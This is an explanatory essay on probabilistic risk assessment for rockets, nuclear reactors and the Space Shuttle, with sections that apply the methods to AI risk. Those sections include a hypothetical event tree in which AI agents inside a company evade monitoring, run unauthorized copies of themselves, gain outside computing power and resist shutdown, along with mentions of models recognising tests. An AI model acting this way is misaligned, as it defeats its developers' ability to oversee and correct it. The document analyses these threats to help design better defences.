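For some simple re-entry capsules, the FAA offers a way to estimate risk without using the failure record of similar systems. The operator lists the ways the capsule could fail in each phase of its return and assigns each a probability of 1. In the FAA's example, these add up to 23 failures in a single flight, which is impossible but makes the estimate cautious. If the calculated danger to the public is still acceptable, the operator doesn't need a better estimate.

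### Which systems count as similar?

Statisticians call the choice of group the reference class problem, and the FAA's guidance contains an example. New rockets from new operators failed on 19 of 67 flights, counting at most the first two flights of each rocket. The FAA then split these flights into three groups, according to whether the operator had built a rocket before and whether the engine was new.

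| Reference class | Failures / flights | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All launches of 19 rocket families (Benjamin and colleagues) | 251 / 3,665 | 7% |
| First two flights, experienced developers (Cross and Vesely) | 15 / 151 | 10% |
| First five launches of 15 families (Benjamin and colleagues) | 21 / 75 | 28% |
| First two flights, new operators (FAA) | 19 / 67 | 28% |
| New operators, highest-risk group (FAA) | 10 / 14 | 71% |
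| New operators, middle group (FAA) | 4 / 27 | 15% |
| New operators, lowest-risk group (FAA) | 5 / 26 | 19% |

A start-up's first rocket could get an estimated failure rate of 28% or 71% from the same 67 flights, depending on how they are grouped. The FAA recommends splitting a group only when there is a logical reason to and the subgroups' rates clearly differ. That test justifies separating the highest-risk group, but not splitting the other two from each other. The group that the FAA expected to be safest actually did slightly worse than the middle one. Narrower groups are more relevant but contain fewer flights. With only 14 flights, the 71% figure is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 45% to 90%.

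The FAA advises operators to compare vehicles' designs, the rigour of their testing, and the experience and safety practices of the organisations that built them. *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, by Williams, Ross and Nieberding, bases its comparison on human causes such as inadequate testing, which it argues lie behind most launch failures, whatever part broke. In a test on one version of the Titan IV rocket, the method predicted a failure rate of 4.5%, against an actual rate of 6.7%. This is weak support for the method, because a single failure in 15 flights would give a rate of 6.7%, and the scores for individual causes matched poorly.

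Analysts can also choose a group because it gives the answer they want. Quigley and colleagues warn that someone could lower an estimate by adding very rare failures to the group. Their method partly corrects for this, because it gives a more varied group less weight, but they still think the method is open to abuse. One safeguard is to fix the criteria for similarity before looking at the failure rates.

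### What class does a new AI model belong to?

A new AI model could be grouped with its developer's earlier models, with other companies' models with similar test scores, or with complex software in general. The developer's earlier models are the obvious choice because they often share training methods, staff and safety practices with the new one, and they may have completed many millions of tasks.

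Hierarchical models, however, assume that the systems are interchangeable before anyone sees their records, so the order in which people built them doesn't matter. That is only roughly true of rockets and a poor assumption for AI models, because later ones are usually more capable. Suppose ten earlier models each completed a million tasks without starting a rogue deployment that could survive attempts to shut it down. Pooling their records gives ten million clean tasks and, by the rule of three, an upper limit of 3 in 10 million per task. But that limit doesn't apply to a new model that can sustain such a deployment if the earlier ones could not.

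Earlier models are a better guide to propensity. If a developer's models have often tried to get around restrictions, and the developer has not changed how it trains them, the next model will probably do so too. New training methods can make such behaviour more or less common.

### When the replacement is more capable

Engineers often argue that a new system must be safe because it improves on an old one with a good record. Littlewood and colleagues worked out how much this argument can support. Suppose the old system fails on a known fraction p of demands, and an assessor has confidence c that the new one is no worse. Before any tests of the new system, the highest expected failure probability consistent with those beliefs is

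1 − c × (1 − p).

With p = 0.001 and c = 0.9, this is about 10%. The assessor has a 10% doubt about the new system, and if that doubt is justified, the stated beliefs allow the system to fail every time. Testing quickly removes such extreme possibilities. Even if the assessor is only 99% sure that the old system's failure probability was at most 0.001, a thousand tests of the new system without a failure bring the worst case down to 0.00104. But no number of tests can bring it below 0.001, just as clean miles could not take the driverless car's assessor past the design target.

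Their most surprising result is that reusing the old system's distribution of failure rates as the prior for the new system is optimistic, even if the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. In one example, the old system's failure probability has a beta distribution with a mean of about 1 in 1,000, and the new system passes 100,000 tests. Reusing the old distribution gives an expected failure probability of about 9 in a million, while the worst case consistent with the assessor's beliefs is 26 in a million. The reused prior gives some probability to the system being very unreliable, which clean tests soon rule out. But the new system might be an improved version of a very unreliable one, good enough to pass the tests but still worse than the reused prior would suggest.

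All of this depends on confidence that the replacement is no worse. An assessor can probably have that confidence in a more capable AI model for ordinary mistakes, such as errors in arithmetic, but not for harms that require ability. Suppose an old model took some harmful action once in a million tasks, and an assessor is only 20% confident that its more capable successor is no worse. The formula then gives a worst case of 80%, which is too high to be a useful bound. After 1,000 clean tests of the successor, the worst case is about 1 in 1,400, compared with 1 in 25,000 if the assessor had started with 90% confidence. The old model's record contributes much less when confidence is low, so the case for safety has to rest on evidence about the new model.

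The record of earlier systems still helps estimate a new system's capability, but mainly as a lower limit. If earlier agents broke out of a test environment, a more capable successor probably can too. If they tried and failed, the successor might succeed. It could still cause harm less often than they did, because better training might make it less likely to try to break out.

Littlewood and colleagues note that the same mathematics applies when the system stays the same but its surroundings change, as with Ariane 5's guidance unit. A company that gives an existing AI model access to more tools or more critical systems can't assume that the model's earlier record still applies.

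It would be more useful for an AI developer to count how often a new release has behaved in some seriously harmful way that no earlier model had, much as Cross and Vesely looked at how often new rockets fail on their first flights. If this had happened with 3 of the last 20 releases, the Jeffreys prior would put the chance for the next one at 3.5/21, or about 17%. That estimate covers any new kind of seriously harmful behavior, not a particular one. It also assumes that the next release is no bigger a step than the previous ones. The FAA treats a significant increase in a rocket's performance as a reason to give its earlier flights less weight.

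## Building a risk estimate from fault trees and event trees

A new reactor has no accident record, but many of its valves, pumps and generators have long failure records. A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) combines these failure records into a risk estimate for the whole plant. Cross and Vesely did a simple version of this for a rocket that is lost if any one part fails. A reactor has backups, so most single failures do no harm, and analysts have to work out which combinations of failures do.

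*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) describes the three levels of nuclear PRA. Level 1 estimates the core damage frequency, the expected number of core-damaging accidents per reactor per year. Level 2 estimates how likely radioactive material is to escape, and Level 3 estimates the harm to people and the environment. The example below is a Level 1 assessment of a very simple reactor, with invented numbers.

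### A small reactor, step by step

The analyst first chooses the starting events, which are disturbances that could cause an accident if nothing stopped them. This reactor has two. It loses its outside electricity supply about once in 20 years (0.05 times a year), and a small pipe breaks and leaks coolant about once in 500 years (0.002 times a year).

An event tree follows each starting event forwards in time and splits at each safeguard, with one branch for success and one for failure. After a loss of outside power, two backup generators should start, and either can run the cooling pumps. If both fail, the operators have a few hours to restore the outside supply before the core overheats, and 20% of the time they don't manage it. Only one path through the tree ends in core damage, and its frequency is

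0.05 × P(both generators fail) × 0.2 per year.

A fault tree is used to estimate the missing probability by working backwards from a failure to its causes. An OR gate means any one of several causes is enough, and an AND gate means all of them must occur together. A generator is unavailable if it fails to start or run (2%), if its fuel pump fails (0.5%) or if it is under repair (0.5%). These causes meet at an OR gate and are all unlikely, so the analyst can add their probabilities to get about 3%. The failures of the two generators meet at an AND gate. If they are independent, the probability of losing both generators is 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009, and the path to core damage has a frequency of 9 in a million per year.

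After a leak, the reactor needs at least one of two injection pumps, which each fail 2% of the time. Both pumps draw water through a single valve, which fails once in 10,000 times. The safeguard fails if both pumps fail or if the valve fails. These are its two minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that defeat it. Its probability of failure is 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.0001 = 0.0005. Multiplying this by the frequency of leaks gives 1 core-damaging leak in a million years.

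The core damage frequency is the sum, 10 in a million per year, or once in 100,000 years. Loss of power accounts for 90% of the total, so better generators would reduce the risk much more than a better valve. A full assessment may cover thousands of such scenarios.

The analyst doesn't know any of these inputs exactly, and usually estimates the resulting uncertainty with Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for each input from a probability distribution, recalculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. Suppose the frequency of power loss and the generators' failure probability keep the same averages, but each has a 90% chance of being within a factor of three of its median. The frequency of core damage from power loss then has a 90% range of about 0.4 to 54 in a million per year.

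The average also rises, from 9 to 14 in a million. The generators are the same model, so if one is less reliable than the analyst thinks, the other probably is too. The simulation has to use the same drawn value for both, because separate draws would miss the increase.

### When backups fail together

Even if the analyst knew the 3% figure exactly, the two generators might not fail independently. They might burn the same contaminated fuel or stand in the same flooded basement, or one technician might have set both up wrongly. Engineers call this common-cause failure. The simplest model of it assumes that a fraction β of each generator's failures comes from causes that disable every generator at once. If each of n generators fails with probability q, then

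P(all fail) ≈ ((1 − β) × q)^n + β × q.

The table uses q = 3% and assumes that one failure in ten has a shared cause.

| Generators | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, with β = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 33 | 1 in 33 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 270 |
| 3 | 1 in 37,000 | 1 in 330 |
| 4 | 1 in 1.2 million | 1 in 330 |

Assuming that the two generators fail independently understates the risk by a factor of four. If the injection pumps have the same proportion of shared failures as the generators, the reactor's core damage frequency rises from 10 to 42 in a million per year.

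The error from assuming independent failures grows with every backup. Under that assumption, going from two generators to four makes a total loss of backup power 1,100 times less likely, but with the shared cause it reduces the chance by only a fifth. Four generators are then about 3,700 times as likely to fail together as the independent calculation implies. Real shared causes sometimes disable only some of the units, and more detailed models allow for that. Still, once shared causes dominate, adding a generator of a different design in a different building reduces the risk more than adding several copies of the first one.

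*The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes a dispute from around 1969 that shows how large the disagreement can be in practice. The dispute was over how often a reactor's emergency shutdown system would fail when needed. General Electric, which built reactors, put the odds of failure at less than 1 in 400 trillion. E. P. Epler, a consultant to the government's reactor safety advisers, estimated 1 in 1,000 after allowing for shared causes such as an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect. A manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor. Other experts' estimates ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000.

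Even slight dependence between component failures rules out a figure like General Electric's. Suppose each part of a shutdown system failed once in 1,000 demands, and one in a million of those failures disabled the whole system. The system would still fail at least once in a billion demands, about 400,000 times as often as General Electric claimed.

### The Reactor Safety Study and its reviewers

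The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, had struggled for years to estimate the probability of a major accident. In 1957 it published an estimate that the worst case could kill 3,400 people, and cited a poll of experts who thought such an accident very unlikely. During an update in the 1960s, one contractor's analysis of limited operating data suggested that a major accident would happen at most once in 500 reactor-years. A second estimate, based partly on judgement, gave probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion. The AEC's staff considered the estimates useless, and the agency didn't publish them.

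Bell Labs developed fault trees for the US missile programme in 1962. In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to apply them to whole power plants. Nearly 60 experts worked on his *Reactor Safety Study*, also known as WASH-1400, which appeared in 1975. It was the first to combine fault trees and event trees systematically to estimate the risk of reactor accidents, and it put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year.

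The study drew fierce criticism, and the NRC, which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work, asked a panel of seven to review it. The panel included critics and defenders of the study, and the physicist Harold Lewis chaired it. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978), Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues concluded that the method was sound and that the NRC should use it more. They could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain it had greatly understated the uncertainty. They blamed thin data, poor statistics and an inability to quantify common-cause failures. They also found the calculations so hard to follow that outsiders could not review them properly.

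The study's treatment of shared causes probably made reactors look safer than they were, but some of its other errors had the opposite effect. It gave operators no credit for improvising during an accident, and it often used the cautious assumptions that regulators prefer. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* replied that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high, but agreed that its error bars were too narrow, by a factor of 13.

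Lewis and colleagues also agreed that no tree can include every scenario, and that analysts can only try to show that the scenarios they left out contribute little to the risk. One member of the group, Frank von Hippel, doubted that analysts could show this for a reactor well enough to be confident that the risk of a core melt was far below the limit set by operating experience.

According to WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, the NRC said in 1979 that it did not regard the study's overall risk figure as reliable. But some of the study's more specific findings held up well. The study had identified small coolant leaks and human error as important contributors to risk, and Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's priorities didn't reflect this. Six months after their review, a stuck valve and a series of operator errors led to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Wellock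 credits the accident with restoring the study's reputation, though how its overall figure compares with the later accident record is a separate question.

### A reactor that has never run

The *Reactor Safety Study* examined plants that were already operating, but designers now have to produce a PRA before they build anything. The NRC first certified Westinghouse's AP1000 design in 2006, 12 years before the first one started up in China. Westinghouse had already estimated its core damage frequency at about 2.4 in 10 million per year, or once in roughly 4 million years, for faults inside the plant during full-power operation. By the rule of three, confirming that figure with 95% confidence would take about 12 million reactor-years without core damage.

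Most of the inputs came from older plants' records of how often pipes leaked and how often power supplies, valves and circuit breakers failed. Westinghouse assumed that the same kinds of equipment would behave similarly in the new design. This is heritage data, and it has the same weaknesses here as it does for rockets. Little data existed for some parts, such as unusually large valves opened by an explosive charge.

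The AP1000's estimated risk is low largely because of its passive cooling. In an accident it relies on gravity, compressed gas and natural circulation instead of pumps that need backup generators, which removes many of the failures in the earlier example. But natural circulation can fail in ways that are hard to put into a fault tree.

Natural circulation works because hot water is less dense than cold water, so it rises while the cold water sinks. The pressure driving the flow is

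Δp = Δρ × g × h,

where Δρ is the difference in density between the hot and cold columns, g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is the height of the loop. A difference of 50 kilograms per cubic metre over 10 metres produces about 5 kilopascals, or 5% of atmospheric pressure. A large pump can produce a hundred times as much. Trapped gas, or slightly more friction than the designers expected, might hardly affect a pumped system but could slow natural circulation too much to cool the core.

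In that case nothing has broken, so there is no component failure to count. Fault trees work best with parts that either work or fail, and Lewis and colleagues had pointed out that real valves sometimes only leak. Analysts can run a simulation of the cooling system many times with different temperatures, friction and amounts of gas, and count how often the core overheats. If it never does in 3,000 runs, the upper limit on the failure probability is about 1 in 1,000. That limit assumes the simulation gets the physics right. An error in how it calculates heat transfer would affect every run, much as contaminated fuel would affect every generator.

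### What changes when the system is an AI model

Analysts can draw an event tree for an AI system much as they would for a reactor. One example from Touzet and colleagues starts when a company releases a model that can write convincing phishing messages. The tree then branches on whether criminals adapt the model, whether existing defences detect the attack, and whether critical infrastructure is compromised. Assigning probabilities to these branches is the difficult part.

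*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why component data won't solve this. Engineers can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers, each with a known failure rate, and combine the rates. Nobody can yet divide a neural network into parts like that. Unlike a valve, a capable model may also find ways around a safeguard that its designers never considered.

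Their method therefore starts from a model's capabilities, its specialist knowledge and what its surroundings allow it to do, and traces paths from these to harm. Analysts also work backwards from possible harms to what would have to be true for them to happen. In a simplified example, the probability of a harmful scenario is

P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misuse occurs).

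Analysts can use test results for some of these steps. If testers got past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, for example, that is partial evidence about how often an attacker would succeed. For the other steps, analysts rely largely on expert judgement.

Because the evidence is weak, Wisakanto and colleagues ask for broad bands instead of exact probabilities. They define nine levels of likelihood, from at least 1 in 10 down to less than 1 in a trillion, and six levels of severity. The bands avoid false precision, but the uncertainty still multiplies when analysts combine steps. If they can place the probability of each of three steps only within a tenfold band, the product could be anywhere within a thousandfold range.

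Their spreadsheet also departs from ordinary PRA by reporting the highest risk level among the scenarios instead of adding up their risks. This keeps a serious scenario from being diluted by an average, but it can hide a large number of moderate ones. Thirty separate scenarios with a 1 in 1,000 chance each add up to about 3%, yet the headline result would be the same as for one of them. A separate table shows how many scenarios fall into each band.

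Touzet and colleagues, who reviewed AI risk modelling in December 2025, found that most researchers either described scenarios without quantifying them or measured capabilities without connecting them to any harm. They argue that a test score is an input to a risk model, not its result. They also found that published estimates tended to neglect how steps depend on each other. For example, attackers learn from their failures, so the 101st attempt in a phishing campaign is not independent of the first hundred. They recommend Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that specify how the probability of each event depends on others.

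### Nine cyberattacks with numbers

Some of the same researchers have built quantified models of this kind. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine types of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by a powerful state. For each, they estimated the expected damage per year as

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success.

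To succeed, an attacker has to complete every step in a chain, such as getting into a network, finding valuable data and taking it out. The probability of each step is conditional on success in the previous step.

The researchers first used past attacks, security companies' data and expert review to estimate the risk without useful AI. They then estimated how each input would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve particular tasks in two cybersecurity benchmarks. Nine human experts gave estimates for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small business. The researchers needed thousands of estimates, so they also prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different kinds of expert. One human specialist checked the results for implausible values.

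The AI available in October 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, compared with no AI. The estimated risk rose significantly further under the assumption that AI could reliably solve every task in both benchmarks. In some scenarios AI mainly increased the number of attacks, and in others it made attacks more successful or more damaging.

In the ransomware scenario, human and AI estimates of the probabilities of individual steps were close, differing by less than 6% on average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the AI's figures were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded, and the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the AI's. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

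Small errors in the probability of each step can greatly change the estimate for a long chain. If an attack has ten steps and each succeeds 70% of the time, the attack succeeds 2.8% of the time. At 80% per step, it succeeds 10.7% of the time. Few experts could tell those two cases apart for an attack nobody has tried. A more capable AI model may also improve an attacker's chances at many steps at once. Murray and colleagues account for some of this by making the steps' probabilities depend on benchmark scores.

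All nine scenarios involve people using AI to attack others, so none is a case of dangerous AI autonomy. Their baselines also come from real attacks by human criminals and governments, and a model of a rogue deployment would have no such baseline.

### An event tree for a rogue deployment

The tree below follows agents inside an AI company that try to run copies of themselves without permission. All the numbers are invented. The first number is based on 100 million tasks a year and one attempt per 10 million tasks.

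| Step | Invented value | Evidence available |
|---|---|---|
| Agents attempt a rogue deployment | 10 times a year | Tests and incident reports, though some models recognise tests |
| Monitoring misses the attempt | 10% | Exercises in which testers imitate a rogue agent |
| The agents gain computing power outside the company's control | 10% | Security tests and real breakouts, such as the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face |
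| They keep themselves running for weeks | 10% | Tests of some of the necessary skills, but no real case |
| Attempts to shut them down fail | 10% | Almost entirely judgement |

If the steps are independent, the result is 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 per year, or one lasting rogue deployment every thousand years. Companies can collect data on the first three rows, but the last two, which reduce the estimate a hundredfold, have the least evidence.

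But the steps are probably not independent, because an agent that can fool a monitor may also be good at stealing passwords and hiding from investigators. Suppose there is a 10% chance that agents are much better at this than their developers believe, in which case each of the four defences fails 80% of the time. In the other 90% of cases, each fails about 2% of the time. The average for each defence is still 10%, so separate tests of each one could give the same overall figures as before. But the probability that all four fail is now

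0.1 × 0.8⁴ + 0.9 × 0.022⁴ ≈ 4%,

instead of 1 in 10,000. The expected number of lasting rogue deployments rises from 0.001 to about 0.4 a year. They would tend to come together, because they nearly all occur in the case where the agents are unexpectedly skilled, so the chance of at least one in a year is about 10%. That is still a hundred times the original estimate.

As with the generators, adding more of the same protection helps little. A fifth defence would reduce the expected number by only 20% if it failed under the same conditions as the other four, but by 90% if it failed 10% of the time regardless of the agents' skill. A physical switch that cuts power to the computers might come closer to the second case than another AI monitor would, but only while the agents are still running on computers the company controls.

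### Does the 1975 precedent apply?

Supporters of AI risk assessment can point out that the *Reactor Safety Study* was crude too. Its data were poor and its error bars were wrong, yet it started a practice that made reactors safer. Murray and colleagues make the related argument that publishing uncertain numbers lets experts see exactly where they disagree.

The 1975 study was useful mainly because it showed engineers which failures mattered most. For one type of reactor, the largest contributor to core melt was a problem with certain valves, and owners of the affected plants had dealt with it by 1978. An AI company could use a tree in the same way. If its staff find that every defence depends on the same monitoring model, they can fix that without knowing whether the total risk is 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000.

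But Rasmussen's team had blueprints, established physics, and failure records for thousands of similar parts, all of which analysts of AI risk lack. The plants also changed slowly, so engineers had years to correct the team's mistakes, whereas AI developers may replace a model before anyone has finished assessing it. Even the ranking of risks, usually the more reliable result, can be wrong if analysts miss a dependence between safeguards.

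The US Navy's programme for keeping submarines watertight requires evidence that inspectors can verify. Touzet and colleagues report that it doesn't certify vessels on the basis of probabilistic estimates, because nobody can verify them. Nuclear regulators require both a PRA and proof that the plant can withstand specified accidents, however unlikely. Touzet and colleagues want the same combination for AI, but acknowledge that developers understand too little about how their models work to give strong guarantees of the second kind.

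Where data are lacking, Lewis and colleagues recommended that analysts still map the possible accident sequences, but state the limits of their knowledge and give at most upper or lower bounds for what they can't quantify. For the tree above, analysts would publish measured failure rates for monitoring and security, but leave the chance of a failed shutdown at anything up to 100% until someone has evidence for a lower figure. Using the figures that assume independence, this raises the estimate from once in 1,000 years to once in 100.

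## Allowing for failure causes nobody has modelled

The event tree for a rogue deployment covered agents inside an AI company. It gave no probability to an agent that starts on a customer's computers, or to an employee who helps one escape. A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) adds up the scenarios on its list, so a missing scenario counts as zero. Wider error bars don't fix this, because analysts calculate them from the uncertainty in the scenarios they did list.

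NASA calls the risk missing from a model's estimate unknown and underappreciated (UU) risk. It comes from causes that are absent from the model and causes that engineers know about but think are much less likely than they are. Benjamin and colleagues argue that for complex systems that have not yet operated, UU risk tends to be considerably larger than the risk in the model. Many of the missing scenarios involve unexpected interactions between subsystems, which engineers rarely discover by testing each subsystem separately. Testing the complete machine in real conditions could reveal these interactions, but usually costs too much to repeat often.

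### How dangerous the Shuttle was

In 1982, the year after the Space Shuttle first flew, the consultancy J. H. Wiggins used engineering judgement to estimate the chance of losing the crew at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 per flight. A year later R. K. Weatherwax of SERA, another consultancy, relied more on failure data and estimated about 1 in 35. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) cites a newspaper report that managers at the time believed the chance was 1 in 100,000, while engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100. NASA's first in-house probabilistic risk assessment, in 1995, covered only part of the vehicle and gave 1 in 131. An unpublished 1998 analysis gave 1 in 234.

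*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used NASA's latest probabilistic risk assessment and 30 years of flight experience to calculate what the risk had been at important points in the programme. The risk was about 1 in 10 for each of the first 25 flights and 1 in 90 by the end.

At a risk of 1 in 10 per flight, the Shuttle had only an 8% chance of completing its first 24 flights without a loss. Either NASA was lucky or the reconstructed risk is somewhat too high. A risk of 1 in 10 is still compatible with the flight record, since the upper limit from 24 flights without a loss was 11.7%.

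The second volume of NASA's *System Safety Handbook* (2014) describes how the reconstructed risk changed between flights. The redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40%, and better protection on the boosters' nose caps cut the remaining risk by 53%, together lowering it from 1 in 10 to roughly 1 in 35. Before the 87th flight, a government directive led NASA to stop using Freon to apply the fuel tank's foam insulation. More debris then hit the Shuttle, and the risk rose by about 80%. Adding vent holes to the foam later cut the risk by more than half. The table uses these changes to compare each estimate with the reconstructed risk at the time.

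| Estimate | Predicted chance of losing the crew | Reconstructed chance | Prediction too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiggins, 1982 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 100 to 1,000 |
| Weatherwax, 1983 | 1 in 35 | 1 in 10 | 3.5 |
| NASA's partial PRA, 1995 | 1 in 131 | about 1 in 35 | 4 |
| Unpublished analysis, 1998 | 1 in 234 | 1 in 20 to 1 in 43 | 5 to 12 |

Weatherwax's 1983 estimate came within a factor of four of the Shuttle's real risk, closer than the 1998 analysis, which had 15 more years of experience to draw on. The Shuttle's programme manager told the newspaper in 2011 that "there was no way to know at the time" what the real risk was, but that is probably true only of the exact figure. Williams and colleagues attribute much of the optimism in the later studies to models that counted hardware failures and left out the human errors behind them.

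### The factor of five

None of these early estimates came from a full PRA, so they don't show how much a thorough one would have missed. To find out, Benjamin and colleagues took the reconstructed risk and removed what engineers had learned from the two accidents. Challenger broke up after hot gas leaked past a rubber seal in one of its solid rocket boosters. Columbia was lost in 2003 because foam from the fuel tank had punctured its wing during launch. The researchers therefore reset the probabilities of a catastrophic booster failure and of a debris strike to their present-day values, each around 1 in 1,000.

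With those two changes, the calculated risk of the first flight falls from 1 in 12 to 1 in 42. Just before the 25th flight, Challenger's last, the actual risk was about five times what a detailed PRA would have given. Before the 87th flight, it was about three times the PRA figure. Engineers knew that the seals could fail in the cold and that foam could damage the vehicle, and there had been warning signs of both, but these causes were underappreciated because a run of successful flights had made people overconfident.

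The factor of five depends on some assumptions. Nobody carried out a detailed PRA in 1986, and a careful analyst might have rated the seals as more dangerous than engineers rated them after the redesign. The researchers also chose which probabilities to reset based on which accidents had happened. If the Shuttle had a third serious weakness that never caused an accident and that engineers still underrate, it is missing from both figures.

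Flying alone also didn't make the Shuttle safer. Hamlin found that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. The risk then fell in steps, mostly after major events such as the two accidents.

### Three core melts in 15,080 reactor-years

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) had even less experience to work from. American reactors of the kind it examined had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. By the rule of three, that record could rule out only a melt rate above 1 in 67 per year, while the study estimated a rate of about 1 in 20,000.

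By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years and had three core-melt accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one accident per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the study's predicted rate of one per 20,000. Benjamin and colleagues add that the first two accidents happened within about the first 4,000 reactor-years, which is ten times the predicted rate. They conclude that the true risk in 1975 was probably four to ten times the study's figure.

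If the study's rate had been correct for every reactor in the world, the expected number of accidents by 2012 would have been 0.75, and the chance of three or more would have been about 4%. The three accidents that occurred are therefore fairly strong evidence that the rate was too low, but they are too few to show by how much. The 95% range for the ratio of the actual rate to the study's rate runs from 0.8 to 12.

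The count also depends on definitions. Three reactor cores melted at Fukushima, but Benjamin and colleagues count them as one accident because they had one cause. Counting them separately gives a total of five, or about 1 in 3,000. Broader definitions of core damage give eight or more accidents.

The study covered only American water-cooled reactors, not Soviet designs like Chernobyl's. It also gave its accident probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five in each direction, so its range extended up to 1 in 4,000 and included the observed rate. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) report in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* that critics made this kind of comparison after Fukushima, and that George Apostolakis, then an NRC commissioner, worried that it was oversimplified.

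Benjamin and colleagues attribute only Fukushima to a known risk. At Three Mile Island, the control room's instruments didn't show operators clearly what was happening, a problem the study had not allowed for. At Chernobyl, operators took harmful actions of a kind that risk analyses of the time didn't cover. On this reading, known causes produced one accident in about 15,000 reactor-years, close to the prediction, and UU causes produced the rest. But others could classify the accidents differently. Three Mile Island involved a small leak and human error, both of which the study had warned about, and some would call Fukushima's tsunami an underappreciated risk.

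### NASA's margin

Engineers routinely hold back some of a spacecraft's permitted mass and budget for surprises. They have good reason to, since the Shuttle programme cost 4.6 times its original estimate after adjusting for inflation. But NASA had not required a similar reserve when comparing a calculated risk with the maximum it would accept. In its report for 2014, the agency's safety advisory panel warned that the actual risk of NASA's new rocket and crew capsule could be significantly higher than the calculated risk, especially on early flights.

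The remedy in NASA's handbook is to set a stricter limit for the known part of the risk:

limit on known risk = limit on total risk / (total risk ÷ known risk).

Suppose NASA will accept a 1 in 100 chance of losing a new vehicle, and experience with similar programmes suggests that the total risk is five times the known risk. The risk calculated in the PRA must then be no more than 1 in 500. A design with a calculated risk of 1 in 200 would fail this test, though it would have passed without the margin.

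The ratio depends on the design and the organisation that builds it. Benjamin and colleagues list factors that raise the ratio, including new technology, complex connections between subsystems, designs scaled up beyond the designers' experience, weak oversight of contractors, and managers who don't put safety first. They consider pressure to meet tight schedules and budgets especially important. One method for estimating human error multiplies the probability of a mistake by five when time is constantly short.

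| Total risk ÷ known risk | Type of system | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Has completed at least 125 flights or operating cycles, and its risk has levelled off | The Shuttle and three rocket programmes after 125 flights |
| 2 | New, with mild time pressure at most, safety ahead of cost and schedule, and no significantly new technology | Delta's first 75 flights |
| 3 | New, with moderate time pressure and safety no higher a priority than cost; or with greater time pressure and new technology, but safety first | Atlas's first 75 flights; the Shuttle's, if it had had the improvements made after Columbia |
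| 5 | New, with significant time pressure, new technology, and safety no higher a priority than cost or schedule | The Shuttle's first 75 flights |
| 10 | New, with extreme time pressure, safety well behind schedule, and technology far beyond the designers' knowledge | The first 75 flights of the Soviet Soyuz and Molniya rockets |

These ratios come mainly from four launch programmes. Most early rockets never had a PRA, so the researchers inferred the rockets' known risk from their later failure rate, after engineers had fixed the early faults. NASA says the figures illustrate a way of thinking and that other interpretations of the data may be equally valid. The ratios also assume a full PRA whose results are consistent with experience of similar systems. They can't correct an estimate like Wiggins's, which was too low by a factor of at least 100.

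Multiplying the known risk by a ratio, instead of adding a fixed amount, assumes that known and UU risks rise and fall together. Sometimes they do. After Columbia, astronauts began inspecting the Shuttle in orbit for foam damage, which also helped them find damage from meteoroids and space junk. But a narrow repair affects only one cause. Suppose a vehicle has a known risk of 0.2% and a UU risk of 0.8%, and engineers halve the known risk by replacing a bad valve. The total risk falls only from 1% to 0.9%, but an analyst who still multiplies the known risk by five will report 0.5%.

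### Solving for the missing part

In *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Everett and Dezfuli (2018) include unknown causes in the fault tree by adding a branch for "anything else" beside the listed causes of each failure. Giving that branch a probability is difficult because it contains nothing to count.

They work backwards from the total. Let P_K be the probability of failure from known causes, P_U the probability from unknown causes and P_T the total. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the system survives only if it avoids both:

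1 − P_T = (1 − P_K) × (1 − P_U), so P_U = (P_T − P_K) / (1 − P_K).

Suppose the PRA of a new rocket gives P_K = 0.1, but the record of similar rockets suggests P_T = 0.3. Then

P_U = (0.3 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1) = 0.22.

The answer is slightly more than 0.2 because both kinds of failure would occur on about 2% of flights, and the total counts those flights only once. When both probabilities are small, the unknown part is very nearly the total minus the known part.

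In practice the analyst is unsure of both inputs. In their example, Everett and Dezfuli give P_K a distribution with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and P_T one with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1. P_U then has a mean of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.07. They assume that if the known risk is higher than expected, the unknown risk is too, which might happen if the builder has a poor safety programme.

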